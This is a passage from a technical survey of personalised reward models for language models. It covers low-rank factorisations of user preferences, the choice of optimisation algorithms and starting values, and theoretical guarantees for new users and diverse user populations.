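The same remark gives a sample size of order $d_1d_2/\epsilon$ for full fine-tuning and attributes it to Zhu and colleagues. Their value gap is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the dependence on $\epsilon$ should again be $1/\epsilon^2$. The published version by Liu and colleagues still has $1/\epsilon$ in all of these formulas.

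The remark also leaves out $\nu$. The theorem requires $1/\nu$ times as many comparisons, so the bias should be $(T/N)^{1/4}/\sqrt\nu$. In the example with the imperfect reference, including $\nu$ doubles the bias from 0.55 to 1.1.

For the linear model with 41 parameters per user and a target gap of 0.1, the two omissions together understate the data requirement by a factor of about 80. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the printed formula gives about 410 comparisons per user. Replacing $1/\epsilon$ with $1/\epsilon^2$ raises this to about 4,100. With eight equally important directions and weights of length 1, $\nu$ is 1/8 and the requirement becomes about 33,000. The change to $1/\epsilon^2$ affects full fine-tuning and shared corrections equally, so it does not alter which needs more data, but the factor $1/\nu$ applies only to shared corrections and removes part of their advantage.

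## Algorithms and the starting values of the search

The error bounds assume that the search has found the best-fitting parameters. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, for example, maximises the likelihood in a single line. In practice, an optimiser starts from some basis $V$ and weights $w_i$, improves them step by step, and can stop at a poor solution.

The search does not have to reach the exact maximum. For exact low rank, the proofs require only that the estimate fit the observed choices at least as well as the true parameters do. Researchers can check this condition when they simulate preferences from known parameters, but not with real annotators.

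### Two convex problems inside a harder one

For a fixed $V$, finding the user weights is ordinary logistic regression, and so is finding $V$ for fixed weights. Both problems are convex.

The joint problem is not convex, as the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo shows. Reversing the signs of $V$ and of all three weights leaves the log-likelihood of their four choices at −1.19. Halfway between these two solutions, $V$ and all the weights are zero, so every choice has a probability of 50% and the log-likelihood falls to $4\log 0.5 \approx -2.77$. In a convex problem, the halfway point would fit at least as well as the two solutions.

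### Two algorithms

Joint gradient descent changes everything at once. Let

$$g_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_{ij}^\top Vw_i)\big)\,\Delta_{ij} .$$

Each comparison counts in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the response the user rejected, so surprising choices count most. By the chain rule, the gradients of the log-likelihood are

$$\nabla_V\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_iw_i^\top,\qquad \nabla_{w_i}\,\ell=V^\top g_i .$$

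The algorithm takes small steps along both:

```
choose V, w_1, ..., w_N and a step size η
repeat until the likelihood stops rising:
    for each user i:
        g_i ← sum over j of (1 − σ(Δ_ij · V w_i)) Δ_ij
    A ← sum over i of g_i w_iᵀ
    for each user i:
        w_i ← w_i + η Vᵀ g_i
    V ← V + η A
```

Alternating minimisation solves the two convex problems in turn:

```
choose V
repeat until the likelihood stops rising:
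    for each user i:
        w_i ← the best weights for user i, given V
    V ← the best basis for all users, given the weights
```

No step of alternating minimisation can lower the likelihood. The method can still stall where changing $V$ alone or the weights alone brings no improvement, but changing both together would.

The first step also needs a penalty or a limit on the length of the weights, because users with few comparisons would otherwise often get infinite weights.

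### Why one factor starts at zero and the other at random

If $V$ and all the weights are zero, both gradients are zero, because each contains the other factor:

$$\nabla_V\,\ell=\sum_i g_i\,0^\top=0,\qquad \nabla_{w_i}\,\ell=0^\top g_i=0 .$$

Gradient descent therefore never leaves this point, even though it is not a maximum.

Low-rank adapters avoid the problem by setting one factor to zero and drawing the other at random. Their product is still zero, so the model starts with exactly the same predictions as the reference parameters, but the zero factor has a non-zero gradient and starts to change. The random numbers must also differ between columns. If each user's $k$ weights were all equal, every column of $V$ would receive the same gradient at every step, and the model would never use more than one direction.

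The first steps of the search depend on which factor starts at zero. If $V$ is random and the weights are zero, the weights move first, and they can only use the random directions in $V$. Eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average 0.2% of the squared length of $g_i$, so the search makes little progress until $V$ has turned.

In the first of the three starts that Liu and colleagues compare, $V$ is zero and the weights are random. After one step, $V = \eta\sum_i g_iw_i^\top$, so each column is a random mixture of the users' gradients. Such a mixture tends to point towards directions in which many users have large gradients, which are the directions a shared basis should contain.

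### Spectral starting values

A singular value decomposition can find those directions without random mixtures. When all predictions are 50%, $g_i$ is half the sum of user $i$'s feature differences, chosen minus rejected. The average of these differences, $a_i$, is a crude estimate of the user's taste, and the $k$ leading left singular vectors of the matrix $(a_1, \dots, a_N)$ can serve as the starting basis.

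A short calculation shows when this works. Suppose that the difference in features between the first and second response in a pair is Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Then the expected value of $a_i$ is $c_i\theta_i$ for some positive number $c_i$, and

$$\mathbb E\big[a_ia_i^\top\big]=\frac1n I+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)c_i^2\,\theta_i\theta_i^\top .$$

The first term is the same in every direction, so with enough users the leading directions are those of the shared space. The second term vanishes when each user makes only one comparison, so every user needs to make at least two. Real features are correlated, so they have to be rescaled first.

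PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, decomposes a table of choices instead. The table has a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, with a 1 where the user chose the first response and a 0 where they chose the second. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the $k$ strongest patterns of the table.
2. Split each pattern into $k$ numbers per user and $k$ numbers per pair, dividing the singular value equally between them.
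3. Train the reward network to reproduce the numbers for the pairs, using squared error.
4. Improve the network and the user weights together by maximising the likelihood, with a penalty on the weights.

The table is a reasonable stand-in for the log-odds because $\sigma(t)\approx\frac12+\frac t4$ when $t$ is small. After subtracting 1/2 from every entry, the expected table is about a quarter of the log-odds table and has nearly the same low-rank structure. PReF's published algorithm omits the subtraction, so it may waste one of the $k$ patterns on fitting the constant 1/2.

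Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds. When they replaced the decomposition with random starting values, the results varied much more between seeds, especially for new users.

This approach requires several users to judge the same pair, which never happens in the original PRISM data. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the choices of 50 PRISM participants for each pair. These roughly 110,000 simulated choices fill only about 3% of the table. The user averages $a_i$ do not require this overlap because they use the features of the responses.

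### Learned starting weights

A method can also learn its starting values from earlier users. *Meta Reward Modeling* (2026) does this for the user weights. Such methods generally give everyone the same starting weights $w^{(0)}$, adjust them to each user with a few gradient steps, and measure the error on that user's other comparisons. Training then changes $w^{(0)}$ to make this error small on average.

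Bose and colleagues explain that methods such as LoRe keep $V$ fixed for a user who joins later, which leaves only the convex problem for the weights. With a suitable penalty, an optimiser run to convergence would find the same weights from any start. A learned start makes a difference because the optimiser stops before it converges.

Suppose a new user has made ten comparisons, which cover the shared directions equally and have close to even odds. The log-likelihood then has a curvature of about $10/4 = 2.5$ in each direction. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step closes about a quarter of the gap between the current weights and the user's own best fit, so about 42% of the gap remains after three steps ($0.75^3 \approx 0.42$). Stopping there gives weights between those of a typical user and this user's own best fit, much as a penalty that pulls the weights towards $w^{(0)}$ would.

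### Convergence theorems for squared loss

The most detailed theorems concern an easier problem, in which each user reports a score $y_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}^\top V w_i$, possibly with noise, instead of making a choice. The loss is the squared error of the predicted scores. The features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

*Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) studies data that stay on users' devices. In each round, every device finds its user's best weights exactly and takes one gradient step on $V$, and a server averages the results. *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* (Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues, 2021) analyses the full alternating method, which also updates $V$ exactly.

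Collins and colleagues measure error by the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true spaces. Let $s_0$ be its starting value and $E_0 = 1 - s_0^2$. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the weight matrix, so $\kappa = 1$ if the weights vary equally in all shared directions. If all users take part and the step size is the largest that the theorem allows, the error after $T$ rounds satisfies

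$$s_T\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac{E_0}{8\kappa^2}\Big)^{T/2}s_0 .$$

Thekumparampil and colleagues use the subspace distance. The table compares the two theorems for $d = 4{,}096$, $N = 1{,}000$, $k = 8$ and $\kappa = 1$. The last row omits constants and some logarithms, and uses $s_0 = 3/4$ for the gradient method.

| | One gradient step on $V$ | Exact update of $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the scores | none | allowed |
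| Required start | $s_0$ below 1 | subspace distance at most 3/4, or a smaller constant |
| Rounds needed to halve the error | 25 if $s_0 = 3/4$ | 1 |
| Scores per user | 20,000 in each round | 260 without noise |

The figure of 20,000 comes from the condition $n \gtrsim \kappa^4k^2\big(d/N + k\log N\big)/E_0^2$. The theorem doesn't help in this example, since 4,096 noiseless scores would determine a user's reward without sharing information across users. It helps when there are many more features, because with 1,000 users each extra feature adds little to the required $n$.

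The exact method needs far less data. When the weights have length 1, noise of variance 4, which corresponds to choices with nearly even odds, raises the requirement from 260 to about 1,900 scores per user. That is still less than half the number of features, so the theorem does not need the condition $n \gg d$ that limits the maximum likelihood theorems for linear features.

Thekumparampil and colleagues' bound also depends better on the number of users. For weights of length 1 that vary equally in all directions, the squared subspace distance falls to about $\tau^2k^2d/(nN)$, where $\tau^2$ is the noise variance, and this goes to zero as users are added. The corresponding maximum likelihood bounds contain an additional $k^2/n$ term, which does not shrink with more users. A version of this theorem for comparisons would therefore improve the statistical guarantees as well as the computational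 ones.

The proof requires estimates that are independent of the data used to improve them. So each round takes a new group of users, fits their weights on half of their scores, and updates $V$ on the other half. Practical training reuses all the data in every round.

The number of scores per user must also grow with $\log N$. Among many users, a few will by chance have features that cover the current directions poorly, and their weights will be badly wrong. A second algorithm by Thekumparampil and colleagues leaves such users out of the update of $V$. If the noise is small enough, this removes the dependence on $N$, but the starting value must then be within a distance of order $1/\log N$.

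### How much the start matters

A random start is far from what these theorems require. In the example, a random eight-dimensional space has a subspace distance of about 2.83 from the true one, almost the maximum of $\sqrt8$. Collins and colleagues' theorem formally allows such a start, but the sample size it requires includes a factor of $1/E_0^2$. For a single shared direction, this factor is about 5 when $s_0 = 3/4$, but typically about 17 million when the start is a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

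Yet Thekumparampil and colleagues started the search from random values in all their simulations, which had 100 features and five shared directions. With 200 users and 25 scores each, 20 rounds brought the error down in proportion to the noise. They suggest that the condition on the starting values may be an artifact of the proof.

With unlimited data, one round of updates is enough from almost any start, which explains why a random start can work. Given $V_0$, the best weights are $V_0^\top\theta_i$. Given those weights, the best new basis lies in the true space, and it spans that space unless some true direction is perpendicular to all of $V_0$. The update of $V$ has the same property for comparisons if the feature differences are Gaussian and uncorrelated, because the parts of the features outside the true space are then independent of users' choices. A poor start is harmful only because,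 with limited data, noise can hide the small part of it that points in the right direction.

To guarantee a good start, both papers turn to the method of moments, which takes the leading eigenvectors of the average of $y_{ij}^2\,\Delta_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^\top$. For Gaussian features, each user's expected contribution is

$$\big(\|\theta_i\|^2+\tau^2\big)I+2\,\theta_i\theta_i^\top ,$$

so the leading eigenvectors span the shared space. This estimate is only good enough for a start, because some of its error remains even when the scores contain no noise.

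The method does not work for comparisons. If $y$ is 1 for one choice and −1 for the other, $y^2$ is always 1, so the average depends only on which pairs the users saw. The user averages $a_i$ would have to replace this average.

### Theorems that cover comparisons

The existing theorems for logistic choices concern tables of items or a single shared direction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give each item one score shared by all users, and each user one accuracy level that multiplies the scores. This is the case $k = 1$ without text features. They call their method alternating gradient descent, but both updates use the values from the previous round, so it is joint gradient descent in the sense used here.

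Jin and colleagues prove that if the starting scores and accuracies are close enough to the true ones, the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches a statistical error of order $M^2\log(NM^2)/(Nn)$ for $M$ items. With one user, this matches the best known bound for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

For tables of higher rank, *Low Rank for Rank* proves a guarantee for a method that needs only one round of refitting. The method divides the comparisons into three parts. It uses the first part to compute a nuclear-norm estimate, whose leading singular vectors give each task $k$ starting numbers. It then uses logistic regression to refit the $k$ numbers of each language model on the second part and those of each task on the third. Because the nuclear-norm problem is convex, the method does not depend on a good initial guess.

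None of these theorems covers several shared directions over text features, which is the case that matters for personalised reward models. The bounds for squared loss are a guide to what a proof for that case might achieve.

### One reliability weight per worker

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a different algorithm for a model like that of Jin and colleagues. Worker $i$ prefers item $a$ to item $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_i(r_a - r_b))$. The reliability $\beta_i$ is 1 for a careful worker, 0 for one who chooses at random and −1 for one who deliberately reverses the ranking.

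The algorithm is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which replaces a difficult likelihood with a sequence of easier ones. Let $t$ be the log-odds that the current model gives to an observed choice. The method replaces $\log\sigma$ with a parabola that touches it at $t$ and is nowhere above it. The new problem treats the choice as a reported score of $1/(2q)$ with weight $q$, where

$$q=\frac{\tanh(t/2)}{2t},\qquad q=\tfrac14\ \text{ if } t=0 .$$

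A choice with even odds, for example, counts as a reported difference of 2 with weight 1/4. This turns logistic comparisons into a weighted squared loss. For fixed rewards, the best reliability has the closed form

$$\beta_i=\frac{\sum_j\delta_{ij}}{2\sum_jq_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}^2},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. For fixed reliabilities, the rewards are the solution of a linear system. The algorithm alternates between these two updates, then recomputes the parabolas.

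Because each parabola is a lower bound that touches the true curve, moving to a higher point on the parabola cannot lower the true likelihood. Shejole and colleagues conclude that the method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This point may not be the global maximum.

They also argue that, within each round, every local optimum of the squared-loss problem is close to the global one. The conditions are very restrictive:

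- Rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfectly reliable worker chooses the better item at most 55% of the time.
- The number of comparisons is at least a large multiple of the number of workers times the number of items.
- No worker's comparisons form a cycle, such as A with B, B with C and C with A.

The last two conditions contradict each other. If a worker's comparisons contain no cycles, there must be fewer of them than there are items, so the total across workers is less than the number of workers times the number of items. The constants in the proof require more than 200,000 times that product. The proof also checks its main condition for one matrix at a time, but the theorem it relies on requires the condition to hold for all low-rank matrices at once. These problems do not affect the argument that the likelihood never falls.

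The practical results are better than the theory. Shejole and colleagues tested the method on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces is older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, about the same as Jin and colleagues' method (79.20%) and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model (79.01%), but it took 7 seconds, compared with 83 for Jin and colleagues' method.

The search starts with all rewards at 0 and all reliabilities at 0.8, the same pattern as in low-rank adapters. The published algorithm updates the reliabilities first. Because all rewards are 0, the regularised formula would then set every reliability to 0 as well, and both factors would stay at 0. The code therefore presumably updates the rewards first.

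Other common starting values for the reliabilities made little difference to accuracy. Shejole and colleagues report that positive and negative starts of the same size performed identically. But reversing the sign of every reliability also reverses the ranking, so this result is possible only if the code or the evaluation corrects the sign.

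## Guarantees for new users and the diversity of users they require

Most of the theorems so far bound errors for the people whose comparisons trained the model, but a deployed model also has new users. The usual procedure keeps the shared basis $V$ fixed and fits only the new user's $k$ weights. This works only if the training users' comparisons have already revealed the directions the new user cares about.

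### Variation within and between users

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) study this problem for the factorised reward in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They assume that the training users, whom they call raters, are drawn independently at random from the same population as new users. Each of the $N$ raters makes $n$ comparisons.

A predictor $c$ takes a user, a prompt and two responses, and returns the probability that the user prefers the first response. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the actual choice, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $L(c)$ be the average loss over the whole population and $\hat L(c)$ the average over the training data. Proposition 1 concerns a single predictor chosen in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

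$$|L(c)-\hat L(c)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{3N}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,gN\Big(\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{n}+v_{\text{between}}\Big)}\,\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac2\delta .$$

Here $v_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one user's comparisons, averaged over users, and $v_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across users. The proof treats each user's average loss as one observation with variance $v_{\text{within}}/n+v_{\text{between}}$. It then applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its mean.

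The table shows the bound for $\delta=0.05$, a within-rater variance of 0.04 and a between-rater variance of 0.01.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

When the number of raters is fixed, more comparisons from each rater reduce only the variation within raters, so the bound tends to a positive constant. With 100 raters, unlimited comparisons from each barely improve on 100 from each. The bound tends to zero at the rate $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of raters $N$ grows, even if each rater makes a single comparison. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different rater.

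### Why one comparison per rater cannot train the model

Proposition 1 describes how accurately a sample measures the loss of a finished predictor. It involves no fitting, which is why the advice above seems to conflict with the $k/n$ term in the earlier theorems. That term means that a user's $k$ weights cannot be estimated well from fewer than about $k$ comparisons.

Proposition 2 covers the predictor $\hat c$ that fits the training data best. Let $c^*$ be the best predictor in the class for the whole population. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

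$$L(\hat c)\le L(c^*)+2\inf_{\alpha}\left[\frac{1}{3N}\left(g_\alpha+\sqrt{g_\alpha^2+18\,g_\alpha N\Big(\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{n}+v_{\text{between}}\Big)}\right)+2\alpha\right],$$

where $g_\alpha=\ln(2|\mathcal C_\alpha|/\delta)$ and the variances are those of the most variable predictor in the class. The number $|\mathcal C_\alpha|$ measures capacity, much like the box counts in the earlier proofs. It is the number of predictors needed to come within $\alpha$ of the loss of every predictor in the class.

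Barreto and colleagues' general bound on the capacity $\ln|\mathcal C_\alpha|$ is proportional to the number of users. If each of $N$ users has $k$ free weights, $\ln|\mathcal C_\alpha|$ is roughly $Nk\ln(1/\alpha)$. The expression in square brackets is then at least about $\tfrac23k\ln(1/\alpha)+2\alpha$, however large $n$ is. Since no loss exceeds 1, the guarantee is vacuous. If each rater counts as one observation, there is only one observation for every $k$ unknown weights.

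Barreto and colleagues avoid this by including the weight fitting in the predictor. For each user, the predictor receives $\hat n$ separate comparisons, fits the weights to them, and then predicts. The weights are no longer free parameters, so only the shared basis adds to the capacity. The need for about $k$ comparisons is now reflected in $L(c^*)$, the best loss any basis can achieve after $\hat n$ comparisons from each user. If $\hat n$ is far below $k$, this loss is usually high, and recruiting more raters does not lower it.

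The separate comparisons also change the best way to allocate a fixed total of comparisons. Suppose that fitting takes 30 comparisons per rater and that the variances are as before. With one further comparison per rater, 10,000 comparisons are enough for only 322 raters, and the bound of Proposition 1 is 0.038. With 11 further comparisons per rater, they are enough for 243 raters, and the bound falls to 0.026, which is close to the minimum.

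Fewer than $k$ comparisons can still help if the fit stays near a sensible starting point. In a test with artificial users and 32 learned directions, Barreto and colleagues found that accuracy for new users rose from 55% after one comparison to 71% after ten and 79% after 90.

Proposition 2 also implies that personalisation is worth avoiding when all users agree, because separate weights then cannot lower $L(c^*)$ and their extra capacity loosens the bound.

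The paper also gives a bound that does not grow with the number of users, but it covers a class of models that is of little use for personalisation. These models are logistic regressions on the concatenated embeddings (numerical descriptions) of the user, prompt and responses. The user's embedding adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever responses appear, so the model cannot represent a user's preference for one kind of response.

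### Bounds for seen and new users in PAL

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, prove separate bounds for training users and new users. In the version they analyse, each user has an ideal point in the space of features, and the reward of a response falls with its squared distance from that point. The model also learns how to measure distance, through a $d\times d$ matrix $M$. Each ideal point is a weighted average of $k$ prototypes, so the weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe. If the columns of $P$ are the prototypes, the reward is

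$$-(e-Pw_i)^\top M(e-Pw_i)=-e^\top Me+e^\top(2MP)\,w_i+\text{constant} .$$

This is a factorised reward with $V=2MP$, plus a quadratic term that is the same for everyone.

The theorems assume that the two items in each comparison are independent, uniform draws from the unit sphere, which guarantees coverage of every direction. They also assume a bounded loss and limits on the size of $M$ and $V$. For the training users, the average loss on new pairs exceeds the best possible by at most about

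$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2+kd+kN}{Nn}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The numerator is the number of parameters. Once there are at least $d^2$ users, the bound is about $\sqrt{k/n}$, so each user needs on the order of $k$ comparisons. The best earlier result, which did not use prototypes, required about $d$.

With 4,096 features, however, $d^2$ is 16.8 million, so with 1,000 users and $k=8$, the bound falls below 1 only after about 16,800 comparisons per user. Nearly all of these are needed to learn $M$. If $M$ were known, each user would need only 41, as in the linear model. Like the average bound of Park and colleagues, this theorem requires neither user diversity nor a minimum number of comparisons, but it gives no guarantee for any particular user.

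For new users, who also make $n$ comparisons each, the corresponding bound is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2+dk^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac kn} .$$

The term with $N$ is the error from learning the shared part on a limited sample of people, and collecting more comparisons per person does not reduce it. The other term is the error from fitting the newcomer's own weights, which remains however many training users there are. With the same $d$ and $k$, the bound is vacuous unless there are more than 17 million training users, so it is useful mainly for separating these two sources of error.

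Chen and colleagues note that PAL cannot generalise to new users who fall outside the region between the learned prototypes. Simplex weights impose the same limit on LoRe.

### When more comparisons cannot replace more users

In both papers, the bound for new users contains an error term that remains however many comparisons each training user makes. Exact low-rank structure can remove this term. If $k$ training users have linearly independent weights and make unlimited comparisons that cover every direction, their reward directions determine the shared space exactly. A new user in that space then only has to supply enough comparisons to fit $k$ weights. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' theorem, in which the error of the shared space falls as $Nn$ grows if the tail energy is zero.

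Neither Barreto and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues assume that the training users span the tastes of the population, so some error can remain however many comparisons those users provide. If one person in 1,000 has a certain taste, a sample of 100 raters has a 90% chance of containing nobody who shares it, in which case no number of comparisons from those raters will reveal it.

A taste that is rare among the training users causes a milder problem. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training users care only about detail and ten care only about formality, all with weight 1. If the squared error in reward differences averages 0.001 across users, all of it may come from the formality column. That column's squared error is then $0.001/0.01=0.1$, so a new user who cares about formality could face a root-mean-square error of 0.32, even with the exact weights. If the training users were evenly split, the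 worst-case root-mean-square error would be 0.045.

### Kang's theorem

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) examines when a personalised system stops making wrong recommendations. In the online setting, a random user arrives with a random prompt in each round. The system offers a few responses sampled from its current policy, the user picks one, and the system refits its model by maximum likelihood. A round's regret is the expected reward that users would lose if the system always gave the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the user's best one. This measure excludes the reward lost by offering weaker responses in order to learn. In the offline setting, the system learns from a fixed set of choices among responses sampled from the original model.

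The assumptions are:

- There are finitely many users, and the same users keep returning.
- The true model belongs to a known class whose parameters form a compact set (closed and bounded), and rewards change continuously with the parameters.
- In every model in the class, each user's best response to almost every prompt beats all the alternatives by at least a fixed amount $\Delta_{\min}>0$. This is the reward gap.

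Kang's diversity condition requires the users' weights to span the shared directions in which an error could change some user's best response. The condition holds whenever the second-moment matrix of the weights has full rank in every model in the class.

If the diversity condition holds, the total regret stays below a fixed number however long the system runs. If it fails, the worst-case regret after $T$ rounds is at least a constant times $\log T$. This lower bound applies to every method whose probability of sampling each response is within a constant factor of the original model's. Offline, an expected regret of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons. Kang concludes that diversity is both necessary and sufficient for these rates.

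The proofs, however, show that the other assumptions already imply the diversity condition. The offline theorem does not assume diversity, but its proof shows that every model with positive regret predicts choices worse than the true model by at least a fixed amount. The online proof shows that this property is equivalent to diversity. The case in which diversity fails and regret grows as $\log T$ therefore cannot occur under the stated assumptions.

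This holds because the users are fixed. If two models differ on which response is best for Ben, they give him different rewards and predict different choices, so Ben's own comparisons will eventually show which model is right, even if no other user shares his tastes.

### An example with two directions

Suppose that the shared directions are detail and formality, and that Ada, Ben and Cleo have weights $(2,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Their second-moment matrix is

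$$\frac13\sum_i w_iw_i^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which does not have full rank. Yet an error in the formality column changes none of their rewards, so it cannot change anyone's best response. Kang's condition does not require the system to learn that column.

Adding Dana, whose weights are $(0,1)$, means that formality can change a best response, but Dana's choices also provide the information needed to learn it. The matrix becomes diagonal with entries 1.5 and 0.25, so it has full rank.

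If Dana instead arrives after the basis has been fixed, the formality column could point anywhere, and there may be no weights that reproduce her taste. Kang's theorem does not cover this case because it concerns a fixed set of users. For new users, the training users' weights must span all the directions that may matter later.

A direction may also be irrelevant because the available responses don't vary along it. If the candidate responses to each prompt are all equally formal, formality never affects which is best, however much users differ in how they value it.

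### Why the rate is faster than usual

In the earlier theorems, the value gap falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons. Kang's rate is faster because a recommendation can be right even when the estimated rewards are inexact. If every estimated reward is off by less than $\Delta_{\min}/2$, the best response still ranks first and the regret is zero.

Kang also proves that a compact class with a positive gap contains only finitely many recommendation rules, apart from differences that affect almost no prompts. The regret of a model in the class is therefore either zero or at least some positive constant. The probability of choosing a wrong rule shrinks exponentially with more data.

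Suppose Ben compares the same two responses repeatedly and the better one has a reward 0.8 higher, so he chooses it 69% of the time. If the system recommends whichever response wins more often, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error after $n$ comparisons to $e^{-0.072n}$. The expected loss is below 0.01 after 61 comparisons and below 0.001 after 93. Each tenfold reduction takes 32 more comparisons, but would take about 2,900 if the reward difference were 0.08.

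For the full offline problem, the bound on expected regret is

$$2\Delta_{\max}\,G\,e^{-c\,n_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret, $n_{\text{total}}$ counts all users' comparisons, and $G$ is the number of models needed to approximate the whole class closely. Solving for the sample size gives

$$n_{\text{total}}\ge\frac1c\Big(\log G+\log\frac{2\Delta_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

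A low-rank model still reduces the data requirement, since $\log G$ grows roughly with the number of parameters, and only the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is different. In the online setting, the exponentially small errors add up to a finite total, so regret stays bounded. Regret levelled off in Kang's simulations, which the next section describes.

The constant $c$ can be tiny. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest amount by which any model with positive regret predicts choices worse than the truth. For pairwise choices and rewards between −1 and 1, $c$ is about $\gamma^2/928$. If $\gamma=0.01$, the guarantee requires 21 million more comparisons for each tenfold reduction in regret, though the number actually needed may be much smaller.

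The faster rate does not contradict the lower bounds of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ from earlier sections. Those bounds come from problems in which the best responses become harder to tell apart as the sample grows, whereas Kang fixes the minimum gap independently of the sample size.

This assumption excludes most ordinary model classes. Suppose one user's weight on detail can be anywhere between −2 and 2, and two responses differ by one unit of detail. The responses are tied at a weight of zero, so the class has no positive gap. A gap of 0.5 would require the weight to be either between −2 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 2. Any continuous path between models that recommend different responses must pass through a tie, so the class must consist of separate pieces, and the search must stay inside them.

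Kang defends the gap by arguing that people often disagree about close comparisons and that it is natural to treat imperceptible differences as no difference. But a language model can produce many responses that differ by a single word, and these would have to count as one response for the theorem to apply.

### Similar users and diverse users

Kang requires diverse users, and Liu and colleagues' theory requires much the same thing, because $\nu$ measures variation along the weakest shared direction. With a zero reference, an exact low-rank model and an orthonormal basis, Kang's full-rank condition amounts to $\nu>0$. Liu and colleagues, however, interpret a large $\nu$ as a sign that users are similar.

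The table compares three populations under a model with two shared directions and a zero reference. Every user cares about exactly one feature, with weight 1.

| Population | ν | Tail energy per user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cares about detail | 0 | 0 | The second direction is undetermined |
| Half care about detail, half about formality | 0.5 | 0 | The model can learn both directions |
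| Equal thirds care about detail, formality and humour | 0.33 | 0.33 | Two directions cannot represent everyone |

In the last row, users vary in a third direction that the model lacks. Liu and colleagues include an error term for this variation, while Kang assumes there is none. The middle row is the favourable case for both theories because the users vary in all $k$ directions and hardly at all outside them. These users are similar only in that the same few directions describe them all.

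The two theories also treat weak diversity differently. The bounds of Liu and colleagues become large when $\nu$ is positive but small. Kang's full-rank condition either holds or fails, and any effect of weak diversity is absorbed into the constants.

### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

All of these results rely on knowing which user made each comparison. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that, for the probit model, pooled data without user labels can completely hide the structure of people's tastes.

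In this model, the rewards that a random person assigns to $M$ items are jointly normal, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A positive covariance means that people who like one item more than average tend to like the other more as well. The probability that a random person prefers item $a$ to item $b$ is

$$P(X_a>X_b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\mathrm{sd}(X_a-X_b)}\right),$$

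where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and sd is the standard deviation.

The theorem states that for three or more items, infinitely many pairs of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ produce exactly the same pairwise choice probabilities, even after fixing the arbitrary origin and scale of the rewards. This is plausible because three items give only three pairwise probabilities, while four parameters remain free. For example, if all the means are equal, every probability is 50% whatever the covariances are.

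Choices among three items contain the missing information. Suppose that the rewards of responses A, B and C have equal means and variances across people. If the rewards are independent, each response is the best for a third of people. If the rewards of A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and C's is independent of both, C is the best for 43% of people and A and B for 29% each. In both cases, the probability of preferring one response to another is 50% for every pair.

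Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices determine $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for any number of items. Their proof combines best-of-three choices with pairwise ones to obtain the probability of each ordering of three items. When there are only three items, both kinds of choice are needed, because the best-of-three probabilities contain only two independent numbers.

They also give an efficient method whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ after about $M^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations, multiplied by $q^{-24}$ and logarithmic factors, where every ordering of any three items has probability at least $q$. A lower bound shows that the dependence on $M$ and $\varepsilon$ is close to the best possible. However, the guarantee is useless for planning because $q$ is at most 1/6, which makes $q^{-24}$ at least $4.7\times10^{18}$.

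Correlations matter when a system offers several options. In data on sushi preferences, a model without correlations chose two kinds of tuna as the best menu of two. The probit model learned from three-way choices replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. The gains in predicting choices were smaller. On MovieLens film ratings, restricted to films with at least 50,000 ratings, the probit model was right 55% of the time when trained on pairs and 59% when trained on triples, but a model without correlations also reached 59%.

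### How user labels change the problem

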